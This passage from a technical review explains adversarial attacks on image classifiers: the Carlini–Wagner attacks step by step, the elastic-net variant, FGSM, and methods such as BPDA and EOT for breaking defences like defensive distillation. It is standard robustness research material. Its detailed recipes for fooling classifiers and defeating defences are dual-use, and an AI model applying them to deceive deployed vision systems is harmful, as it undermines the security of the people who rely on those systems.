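The averages cover only successful attacks. The lowest in the table is 3.22 for f₂, but that attack failed on more than half of the instances, probably the harder ones. Cross-entropy, which Carlini and Wagner call the worst performer, gave larger perturbations than f₅, f₆ and f₇ but never failed, whereas f₂, f₃ and f₄ failed at least a quarter of the time.

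The case against cross-entropy is also hard to assess because the paper's formulas for f₁ and f₅ can't both be what the researchers ran. The printed f₁ is 1 minus the loss for the target class, so minimising it would push the image away from the target. Using the correct class's loss instead would explain the tiny initial gradients, but then nothing would steer the search towards the target, yet the attack reached randomly chosen targets every time. The printed f₅ is −log(2F_t − 2), where F_t is the target's probability. Since F_t is at most 1, 2F_t − 2 is never positive, and its logarithm is undefined.

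Dropping the final −2 from f₅ gives −log(2F_t), which is zero when the target's probability is one half and equals the target's cross-entropy minus a constant. If f₁ were also the target's cross-entropy, the two would have the same gradients and should have given nearly the same results, but they gave 4.35 and 3.58. At least one of them must have been something else. If f₅ was the target's cross-entropy, its result was within about 3% of the logit margin's.

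The method of keeping pixels within the valid range made less difference. With the logit margin, perturbations were 18% larger with clipping than with the tanh change of variables, and slightly smaller with projection than with tanh. Tanh has the advantage of working with any solver, including those that use momentum.

### The L2 attack step by step

Removing the box constraint allowed Carlini and Wagner to use Adam, an optimiser common in network training. Adam keeps a running average of each variable's gradient and divides it by a measure of that gradient's recent size, so variables with small gradients still move. This partly compensates for the small gradients where tanh flattens out. Ordinary gradient descent, with or without momentum, found equally small perturbations but took much longer.

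The whole attack runs as follows:

1. Choose a target label t and a small starting value for c, and set κ to 0 unless the attacker wants a confident mistake.
2. Convert each pixel of the original image to its value of w.
3. Turn w back into an image, run the network, and add c times the logit margin to the squared L2 size of the change.
4. Backpropagate from this total to w and take one Adam step.
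5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 10,000 times, saving the smallest perturbation that produces the label t.
6. Lower c if the trial succeeded, raise it if it failed, and go back to step 2. Stop after 20 values of c.
7. Start again from several random points around the original image, none further away than the best adversarial example so far.
8. Round every pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. If this spoils the attack, change one pixel value at a time until the label is t again.

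The limits of 20 and 10,000 come from the test of the seven penalties. They allow 200,000 gradient computations for one image, one target and one starting point. Most of these are a precaution, because Adam reached 95% of the optimum within 1,000 iterations in 92% of runs.

Earlier researchers had mostly ignored rounding, and Carlini and Wagner note that it rarely affects an attack that changes pixels by 10% of their range. It matters here because the perturbations are much smaller. The average L2 size for a random target on ImageNet was 0.96, spread over the 268,203 input values of Inception v3. If every value changed equally, each would move by 0.0019, slightly less than half a step on the 256-level scale, and rounding would restore the original image. According to the paper, the one-at-a-time repair in step 8 never failed, and the reported success rates include rounding.

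### Changing as few pixels as possible

Gradient descent can't directly minimise L0, the number of changed pixels. Reducing a pixel's change from 0.10 to 0.05 leaves L0 the same, so the gradient is zero. L0 falls only when a pixel's change reaches exactly zero, and then it drops by one.

Carlini and Wagner therefore use the L2 attack to find which pixels can stay unchanged. The procedure starts with every pixel free to change. After each successful run of the L2 attack, it estimates how much each pixel contributed by multiplying the pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel. It resets the pixel that contributed least to its original value, freezes it there, and runs the L2 attack again on the rest. When the L2 attack fails, the procedure stops and outputs the last successful perturbation.

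The size of the change alone is a poor guide to usefulness. If one pixel changes by 0.3 where the gradient is −2, it lowers the penalty by about 0.6. If another changes by 0.4 where the gradient is −0.1, it lowers the penalty by only 0.04, so it should go first although it changed more. Freezing the pixels with the smallest changes instead gave final counts 1.5 times as high. (The paper's formula picks the lowest product of gradient and change. Helpful pixels have negative products, so taken literally it would freeze the most useful pixel first. The stated aim requires the product closest to zero.)

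Each run starts from the previous solution, which saves much time because freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution little. The constant c starts at 0.0001 and doubles until the run succeeds or c exceeds 10¹⁰. The code in *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) also stops each run at its first success, which makes sense when only the number of changed pixels matters.

The attack ends with a set of pixels that it could not reduce by freezing the next one. A smaller set may still exist, because the attack never unfreezes a pixel, and freezing pixels in a different order can lead to a different set.

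### Limiting the largest change

The L∞ size has a gradient, but it acts only on the largest pixel change. If two pixel values have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, the size term reduces the first change and has no effect on the second, while the misclassification term can increase the second. After one step, the changes might be 0.48 and 0.50, and the size term would then act only on the second. Carlini and Wagner found that the search soon oscillated between such positions and made almost no progress.

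Their remedy is to penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c·f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The printed version leaves out the absolute value, and without it a pixel could darken by any amount without a penalty. The threshold τ starts at 1, where it has no effect. Whenever the solver finds a solution with every change below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when some change stays above τ. In the example, with a threshold of 0.45, the penalty would push both values down together.

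The attack's average L∞ perturbation on CIFAR-10 was 0.013. Reaching that size takes about 41 reductions of τ, and each may need a new search for c. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) ran a version on MNIST that tried every combination of 8 constants and 30 thresholds, with up to 2,000 iterations for each. Because this required so much computation, up to 480,000 iterations per image, its tests covered only 100 images.

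### Comparison with earlier attacks

The figures below are Carlini and Wagner's averages for a randomly chosen target label. Success rates are included only where they were below 100%. JSMA is an earlier attack that changes a few influential pixels at a time. The gradient sign methods shift all pixels by equal amounts, in one step or several.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (Inception v3) |
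|---|---|---|---|
| **L0, in pixels** | | | |
| Carlini–Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| JSMA using logits | 56 | 58 | too costly to run |
| JSMA using probabilities | 45 | 110 | too costly to run |
| **L2** | | | |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| **L∞** | | | |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Gradient sign, several steps | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| Gradient sign, one step | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

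The clearest gains were in L0, where the new attack changed about a third as many pixels as the better version of JSMA on MNIST and under a quarter as many on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it changed 410 of 89,401 pixels, or fewer than one in 200. The paper counts JSMA as failing on every ImageNet photograph, but only because JSMA examines pairs of pixels and these images have too many pairs to search.

For L2, the only earlier method in the comparison is DeepFool, which is untargeted. Its perturbations were about 1.6 times as large as the new attack's on MNIST, five times as large on CIFAR-10 and nearly three times as large on ImageNet when the new attack was given the easiest targets. The comparison leaves out L-BFGS, the method the new attack was designed to repair, so the paper doesn't directly measure how much the repairs helped.

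The L∞ attack was only a little better than the repeated gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks found closer adversarial examples on all three datasets and in every norm, but for the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, their L∞ attack needed a distortion of 0.0092 and the repeated gradient sign method needed 0.0078.

The MNIST figure of 1.76 is about half the 3.47 that the same penalty and box method gave in the test of seven penalties. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so figures from the two tables aren't comparable.

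Carlini and Wagner also started from a completely black image and looked for the smallest change that would make the network classify it as each digit. Earlier researchers had done this with JSMA, which changed more pixels than it needed to, and some of their images looked like the digits 0, 2, 3 and 5. None of the images from Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks looked like a digit.

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran the published code on other networks, using 100 images from each dataset. They tried two targets per image: the next class in the list and the class with the lowest predicted probability. The L0 attack always succeeded. On CIFAR-10 it changed 1.9% of the pixels to reach the next class, compared with 7.9% for JSMA. On MNIST both attacks changed 4.7%, but JSMA succeeded on only 71% of the images.

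The L2 attack did less well on MobileNet, a small ImageNet network, where it succeeded on 90% of images when the target was the next class and 97% when it was the least likely class. The L∞ and L0 attacks succeeded on at least 99% of the same images for both targets. Since the L2 attack doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, the search must have caused most of its failures. The search settings are a likely reason, because the L0 attack uses the same L2 search but keeps raising c until it succeeds.

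### Adding an L1 term

None of the three attacks minimises L1. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, filled this gap with the elastic-net attack, which uses the same logit margin and adds one term:

minimise c·f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

Here β multiplies the L1 size, and setting β to zero gives the Carlini–Wagner L2 problem. The name comes from elastic-net regression, which combines the same two terms to select a few useful variables from many.

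The tanh substitution works poorly with the L1 term, which has a sharp corner at zero. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 under tanh barely changed the average L1 size, from 22.5 to 22.3. Chen and colleagues therefore dropped tanh and added a shrinking operation after each gradient step. This operation returns a pixel to its original value if it has changed by β or less, and otherwise moves it back by β. With β = 0.1, changes of 0.30 and −0.05 become 0.20 and 0. With this method, the same increase in β from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average L1 size from 22.6 to 13.6.

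(Each step shrinks the changes by the full β whatever the step size, so the weight on L1 is in effect β divided by the step size. With their usual settings of 0.001 and 0.01, it starts at 0.1 rather than 0.001.)

With β = 0.001, both attacks succeeded for every random target. The EAD figures below use the successful image with the smallest L1 distortion.

| Dataset | L1 size: Carlini–Wagner | L1 size: EAD | L2 size: Carlini–Wagner | L2 size: EAD |
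|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 22.5 | 14.1 | 1.97 | 2.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet | 232 | 41 | 0.71 | 1.60 |

Each attack produced the smallest distortion in the norm it minimises. EAD also did far better than an iterative gradient method designed for L1, which needed L1 distortions of 32.9 on MNIST, 17.5 on CIFAR-10 and 526 on ImageNet, where it reached only 77% of the targets.

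EAD's examples also transferred better. When Chen and colleagues set κ to 50, nearly 99% of the examples made on an ordinary MNIST network also fooled one trained with defensive distillation. The Carlini–Wagner attack's best rate was about 88%, at κ = 40. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) then applied EAD to an adversarially trained MNIST network. A public contest had limited attacks on this network to an L∞ size of 0.3. Without that limit, EAD produced transferable examples that looked only slightly altered, although some pixels changed by more than 0.3. A network that resists small L∞ changes may therefore still be vulnerable to an attack that changes fewer pixels by larger amounts.

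### How the settings affect the result

Like the L-BFGS method, the attack can stop at a local minimum, so it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. The result depends on where the attacker starts the search and how long they run it. Random starting points make stopping at a poor local minimum less likely but don't rule it out.

People have run the L2 attack with very different settings. The *carlini wagner* attack in Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, a software library for testing classifiers, allows 5,000 iterations per image by default. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) used the attack to test a defence and allowed far fewer iterations.

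| Where the settings come from | Starting c | Values of c tried | Iterations for each | Most iterations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, test of penalties | not given | 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.001 | 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Perceptron Robustness Benchmark | 0.01 | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| *Adversarial Detection and Correction*, MNIST | 100 | 7 | 200 | 1,400 |
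| *Adversarial Detection and Correction*, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 9 | 100 | 900 |

The starting value of c can matter as much as the number of iterations. If a search starts at 100 and halves c after every success, its seventh value is about 1.6. Carlini and Wagner found that values of c above 1 produced larger perturbations than necessary on MNIST, so such a search might never try the best constants. The useful range of c is different for networks whose logits are on a different scale.

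Some software departs further from the original attack. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes the attack as powerful but often much slower than others, and suggests fixing c to save time. *Torchattacks* (2020) presents c as a number the user chooses. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) searches for c, but replaces Adam with gradient descent and a line search that halves or doubles the step. Results that two papers report for "the C&W attack" may therefore come from different searches.

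Coding errors add to the problem. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks and found bugs that kept many of them from reaching better solutions or from running at all.

The amount of computation also limits the attack's uses. Carlini and Wagner report that no attack they tested took more than a few minutes per image, which is fast enough for someone who needs to fool a classifier once. Training a robust model requires far more computation, because the network needs new adversarial examples every time its weights change. At 9,000 gradient computations per image, a single pass through the 60,000 MNIST training digits would take 540 million. Rony (2019), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, calls the attack impractical for training robust models for this reason.

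## Defences that stop the optimiser without removing the examples

Defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner set out to test, had seemed robust mostly because earlier attacks failed to find adversarial examples that still existed.

### Training at one temperature and testing at another

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a smaller one. The large network, called the teacher, assigns each training image a probability for every class, and the smaller one, called the student, learns to reproduce these probabilities. These soft labels carry more information than a single class label. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1", so its soft label also records that this 7 looks a little like a 1.

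Nicolas Papernot and colleagues turned the method into a defence. Their student is the same size as the teacher, and both networks train with a softmax that divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature:

probability of class i = e^(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(Zⱼ/T)

A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defence has four steps:

1. Train the teacher at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
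2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train the student on those probabilities, also at that temperature.
4. Set T to 1 when using the student to classify new images.

Soft labels were meant to reduce overfitting and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples might lie. According to Carlini and Wagner, the defence was first reported to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. On MNIST, the rate fell steadily as the temperature rose, from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

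### How the gradient disappeared

The problem came from changing the temperature in the last step. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the student has to make them about 100 times larger to reach the same probabilities. At test time, the softmax no longer divides them by 100. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

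Suppose the student gives three classes logits of 400, 200 and 0. At T = 100, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 1, the second class has a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't store positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the probabilities are rounded to 1, 0 and 0. If the first class is correct, the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the three logits are exactly zero, so an attacker can't use the gradient of that loss to increase it.

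The L-BFGS method lowers the target's loss instead. In exact arithmetic, the slope of this loss with respect to the target's logit would stay at about −1. But a program that computes the probability and then takes its logarithm rounds the probability to zero, and the gradient it passes back through the softmax is also zero. The attack therefore cannot use the logits' slopes, even though they are still useful.

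Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS worked again if they either used the logit margin from their own attack or divided the logits by T before the softmax. Neither repair changes the network's predictions.

Other attacks failed for different reasons. The version of JSMA that uses logits avoids the rounding, but it weights every logit equally. If changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA rejects the change, even though the least likely class has no chance of winning. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant differences. The one-step gradient sign method also had zero gradients at first, but dividing the logits by T didn't make it succeed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

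### The examples were still there

Carlini and Wagner trained their own distilled networks at T = 100. All three of their attacks succeeded on every image, with these average perturbation sizes for a random target:

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, in pixels | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
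| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They concluded that distillation adds almost no value. The MNIST figures broadly support this, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L∞ perturbations grew by about 80%, which is more than marginal. The perturbations were still very small: an L2 size of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than three steps on the 256-level scale.

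Carlini and Wagner also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. JSMA succeeded less often as the temperature rose, as in the original work. With the L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and the average size of the perturbation was only −0.05, so raising the temperature had not moved the adversarial examples further from the original images.

A second test needed no gradients from the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner made high-confidence examples on an undefended MNIST network and tested them on a distilled one. All of them transferred at κ = 40, twice the confidence needed between two undefended networks. Chen and colleagues found a lower rate at the same κ, which suggests that the result depends partly on the networks.

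Carlini and Wagner argue that any real defence has to stop adversarial examples from transferring from an undefended network, since an attacker could otherwise train such a network and attack that instead. A defence that passes this test may still be weak, because even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

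### Three ways to lose a gradient

Distillation is a case of gradient masking, in which a model gives useless gradients although adversarial examples remain nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" when the design of the defence causes the problem. They describe three kinds:

| Kind | Cause | Example of a defence |
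|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step has no useful slope, or rounding errors spoil it | Turning each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros |
| Stochastic | The defence makes new random choices each time it runs | Resizing and padding the image at random |
| Vanishing or exploding | The gradient passes through a very long chain of computation | Repeatedly adjusting the image to look more like the training data |

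Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers' attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, although two of the six counted as completely broken still had accuracies of 5% and 9%. The partly broken defence, Defense-GAN, still labelled 55% of MNIST digits correctly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the result by saying that the attacks circumvented all seven.

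The other two defences used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below what the original papers claimed.

### Replacing a gradient that doesn't work

When one step of a defence has no useful gradient, an attacker can replace it with a smooth function that behaves similarly, but only on the backward pass. The forward pass still runs the whole defence. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

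Suppose someone defends the two-pixel classifier, g = 4x₁ − 3x₂, by rounding each pixel to the nearest tenth before computing the score. At (0.5, 0.5), a tiny change to either pixel does not change the rounded image, so the gradient is zero. An attacker can still recover the gradient (4, −3) by treating rounding as the identity function on the backward pass. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by 0.06 gives (0.44, 0.56), which rounds to (0.4, 0.6). The score is then −0.2 and the label changes to B.

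The smallest successful L∞ perturbation is now just over 0.05, compared with 0.071 for the undefended classifier. Rounding has removed the gradient but made this image easier to attack.

Thermometer encoding, another of the nine defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its creators reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031, or 80% when they added adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the encoding made it worse. Athalye and colleagues suggest that the network had trained against a weak attack and never learned to resist a stronger one.

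Against a defence that makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many of those choices, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). One defence resized each ImageNet photograph at random and then padded it to 331 by 331 pixels. Its creators tested an attack over a small set of fixed sizes and positions, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They considered an attack over many more computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

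The third remedy is to search only among images that the defence would leave unchanged. Defense-GAN uses a second network, called a generator, to redraw each digit before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect redrawing step wouldn't alter. The actual step did alter them, so they turned to BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of digits.

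### Attacks designed for the defence

All these methods depend on knowing how the defence works. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. White-box access therefore has to include the defence as well as the architecture and weights. If the defence is randomised, the attacker knows how it makes its random choices but not which ones it will make.

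Without that knowledge, a test partly measures how well the defence has been kept secret. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Its creators couldn't compute a gradient through the compression, so they attacked the network without the compression and then ran the resulting images through the defended system. When Pintor and colleagues repeated this kind of test on their own version, accuracy was 74%. Accuracy fell to 1% when they included an approximation of the compression in the attack and made other repairs to it.

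By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To find out whether this had solved the problem, Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Using only known techniques, they reduced the accuracy of every one well below its creators' claims. The creators of 12 defences accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply.

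The 13 defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every defence of the period would have failed. But it does show that running something called an adaptive attack isn't enough. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

k-Winners-Take-All, one of the 13 defences, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive and makes the scores jump. The gradient describes only the small flat area between two jumps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps to estimate the overall slope. This attack reduced accuracy from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for a version with adversarial training.

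That attack computes two million gradients per image. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on computation, so they would not accept the objection that few attackers would do this much. If two models are otherwise equally easy to fool, one isn't more robust just because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

Another defence failed although its gradients were usable. It detected adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and measuring how much the gaps between logits changed. A minimum-norm example lies just past the boundary, so noise often pushes it back. An example from an ordinary fixed-budget attack has the opposite problem, because the search makes the network unusually confident in the wrong label. The detector reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

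Tramèr and colleagues avoided both faults by changing the attack's objective rather than improving its gradient. They chose an ordinary image from another class and searched for a perturbation that reproduced that image's logits. One version of the detector caught only 17% of these examples, and none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

### Signs that the search has failed

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspicious:

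- An attack that takes one gradient step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack that uses no gradients does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation sometimes fails.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising the budget doesn't raise the success rate.

A perfect search would produce none of these results. For example, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey rectangle. No classifier can do better than guessing on identical images, so high accuracy at that budget means the attack failed.

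The original evaluation of thermometer encoding had already shown one of these signs. Adversarial examples made on a different network reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, but the white-box attack left it at 80%.

Pintor and colleagues look for problems inside the search itself. They define six automatic checks, each with a suggested repair:

| What the check finds | Repair |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error | Use a substitute on the backward pass |
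| Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient over many samples |
| The search found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | Return the best image found |
| The loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Take more steps or change their size |
| The attack fools a substitute model but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
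| An attack with no size limit fails | Change the loss |

The third problem is a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD attacks of four popular software libraries. The fourth is running the attack for too few steps, which is very easy to fix. One defence combined several networks trained to disagree, and its original evaluation used only ten PGD steps. Accuracy was 48% after ten steps and zero after 100.

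Pintor and colleagues re-tested seven defences on 100 images each, and their repaired attacks reduced each defence's accuracy to 9% or less. An adversarially trained network included as a control kept 48% accuracy, and none of the checks found a problem.

Defensive distillation was among the seven. The original kind of attack left its accuracy at 95%, and switching to logits reduced it to 1%. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 99% because it has the same rounding problem, but a related attack that uses only logits reduced accuracy to zero. A standard set of attacks can therefore include one that works, but an evaluator who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have greatly overestimated the defence's robustness.

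The checks can't prove that a model is robust, since a search may fail in a way none of them covers, and a warning doesn't prove that a model is weak. Pintor and colleagues tested six more recent robust classifiers and called all six evaluations unreliable because attacks with no size limit had failed on some images. Their rule calls for a warning after only one failure among ten images, and they didn't build stronger attacks to show how far accuracy might fall.

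### Reinforcement learning as a defence in 2026

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network picked a label and received a reward of 1 if the label was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Half the time, the training procedure picked a label at random instead, to encourage exploration.

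On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way labelled 88.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 90.7% for the same network with ordinary training. Under an L2 PGD attack with a budget of 7.0, its accuracy fell to 56%, while the ordinary network's fell to 5%.

The paper's other results show that most of this gap comes from a failed search. Zou and colleagues also ran PGD with L∞ budgets. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation within an L∞ budget of ε has an L2 size of at most ε × √3,072, or about 55ε. In each row below, every perturbation available to the L∞ attack also fits within the L2 budget.

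| L∞ budget | Largest L2 size it allows | Accuracy under L∞ attack | L2 budget | Accuracy under L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 49.3% | 1.0 | 70.1% |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 15.8% | 2.0 | 69.1% |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 4.2% | 3.5 | 65.5% |

If both attacks were run on the same trained network, its true accuracy at an L2 budget of 3.5 is at most 4.2%. The L2 attack left accuracy at 65.5%, so it failed to find existing adversarial examples for at least 61% of the images. The true accuracy at a budget of 7.0 is also at most 4.2%, which is below the 5% that the paper reports for the ordinary network.

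Zou and colleagues attribute the difference between the norms to the L∞ attack using only the sign of each gradient entry, so the disruption affects it less. This may explain why the L∞ search worked better, but the examples it found are just as valid under the L2 budget.

Results from other attacks support the same conclusion. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 16.7% and the ordinary network's to 15.4%. Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and uses no gradients, reduced both to about 12%. Examples made on the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.3%. Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone mainly disrupts the search for adversarial examples and doesn't remove them.

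Zou and colleagues describe AutoAttack as adaptive, but its designers fixed its methods long before this defence existed, so it doesn't meet Athalye and colleagues' definition of an adaptive attack. The transfer test comes closer, because an attacker who knew about the masked gradients might well choose it. Zou and colleagues leave attacks designed specifically for these networks to future work.

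Such an attack could start from their gradient measurements. On the ordinary network, the gradients at consecutive PGD steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the reinforcement-learning network, the cosine similarity was about −0.2, so the search often partly reversed its previous step. Smaller steps might help the attack, as might averaging the gradient over nearby points, which worked against k-Winners-Take-All.

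The paper's stronger claim is that reinforcement learning improves adversarial training. Under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack, the combination kept 36.3% accuracy, compared with 24.9% for adversarial training alone. Under Square Attack, it kept 32.4%, compared with 19.6%. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so masked gradients can't directly explain the advantage there, but longer training might. The reinforcement-learning networks went through the training images 2,000 times and the ordinary networks 100 times. If the adversarially trained versions followed the same schedules, the combined method also made 20 times as many passes through adversarial examples.

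## Fast gradient attacks and why they took over

Most of the attacks that broke these defences took gradient steps within a fixed budget instead of searching for the smallest perturbation. They developed from a one-step method that Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, a year after the L-BFGS attack.

### One step along the signs of the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves the fixed-budget problem under L∞ by treating the loss as linear near the image. With J for the loss and ∇ₓJ for its gradient at x, the approximation is

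J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + Σ (∇ₓJ)ᵢ δᵢ

An L∞ budget of ε allows each δᵢ to lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the other pixels do. The attacker can therefore maximise the sum one term at a time. Each term is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as its gradient entry and is as big as the budget allows, so the solution is

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

The estimated loss rises by ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. Suppose the gradient is (0.3, −2, 0.01) and ε is 0.1. The perturbation is then (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the estimated loss rises by 0.231. The third pixel contributes only 0.001 of that increase, but it changes by as much as the others.

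The attacker then resets any pixel outside the valid range to the nearest limit. If the loss is linear, the result is still the best possible, since each pixel's best value doesn't depend on the others. The attack takes one gradient computation and doesn't require searching for a penalty constant.

Goodfellow and colleagues reported these error rates:

| Classifier | Dataset | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence |
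|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

(A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs.)

Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.25 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of up to 7, about four times that of the perturbations L-BFGS found for two small MNIST networks. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the larger budget by arguing that each MNIST pixel essentially records "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images whose values don't run from 0 to 1, so it isn't directly comparable to the 8/255 used in later tests. On ImageNet, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change GoogLeNet's label for a photograph. This is about the smallest step an 8-bit image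 can record on that network's input scale.

### Too linear to resist

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets of the space of images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that nothing so exotic was needed. As the two-pixel example showed, changing n inputs by ε can shift a linear score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. If ε and m are both 0.01, the shift is 0.08 for an MNIST digit and 15 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. (The paper's formula for the perturbation leaves out ε, but the result includes it.)

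The comparison assumes that the average weight stays the same as images get larger. If m shrank in proportion as n grew, the shift would stay the same.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. Rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, are piecewise linear, and so are maxout units. Sigmoid units are curved, but people tune sigmoid networks to keep the units mostly in the steep middle of the curve, which is nearly straight. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore predicted that a perturbation designed for a linear model would also damage a deep one, and took the error rates above as evidence. Carlini and Wagner later found that the target class's logit rises almost linearly as an image moves toward an adversarial example, which also fits this account.

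For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM is exact. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the score be s = w·x + b. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−ys)), which always rises as ys falls. The worst perturbation in the L∞ box lowers ys by ε‖w‖₁, and the worst-case loss is

ln(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − ys))

(The printed version also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y. For images with y = −1, that would make the attack reduce the loss.)

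In the two-pixel example, the perturbation that lowered the score from 0.5 to 0.15 with a budget of 0.05 raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.62, the largest increase possible within that budget. On real digits, a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on unperturbed images and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25.

L1 weight decay adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, so it penalises large weights on every image. The formula also shows that training on worst-case inputs instead puts this term inside the loss function, where it has little effect once the model is confident enough. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks successfully with adversarial examples at ε = 0.25, but even an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left more than 5% error on the training set.

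### Repeating the step

One step is exact only while the gradient keeps its signs. The remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient each time. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues introduced this iterated version in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). It works as follows:

1. Start from the original image x.
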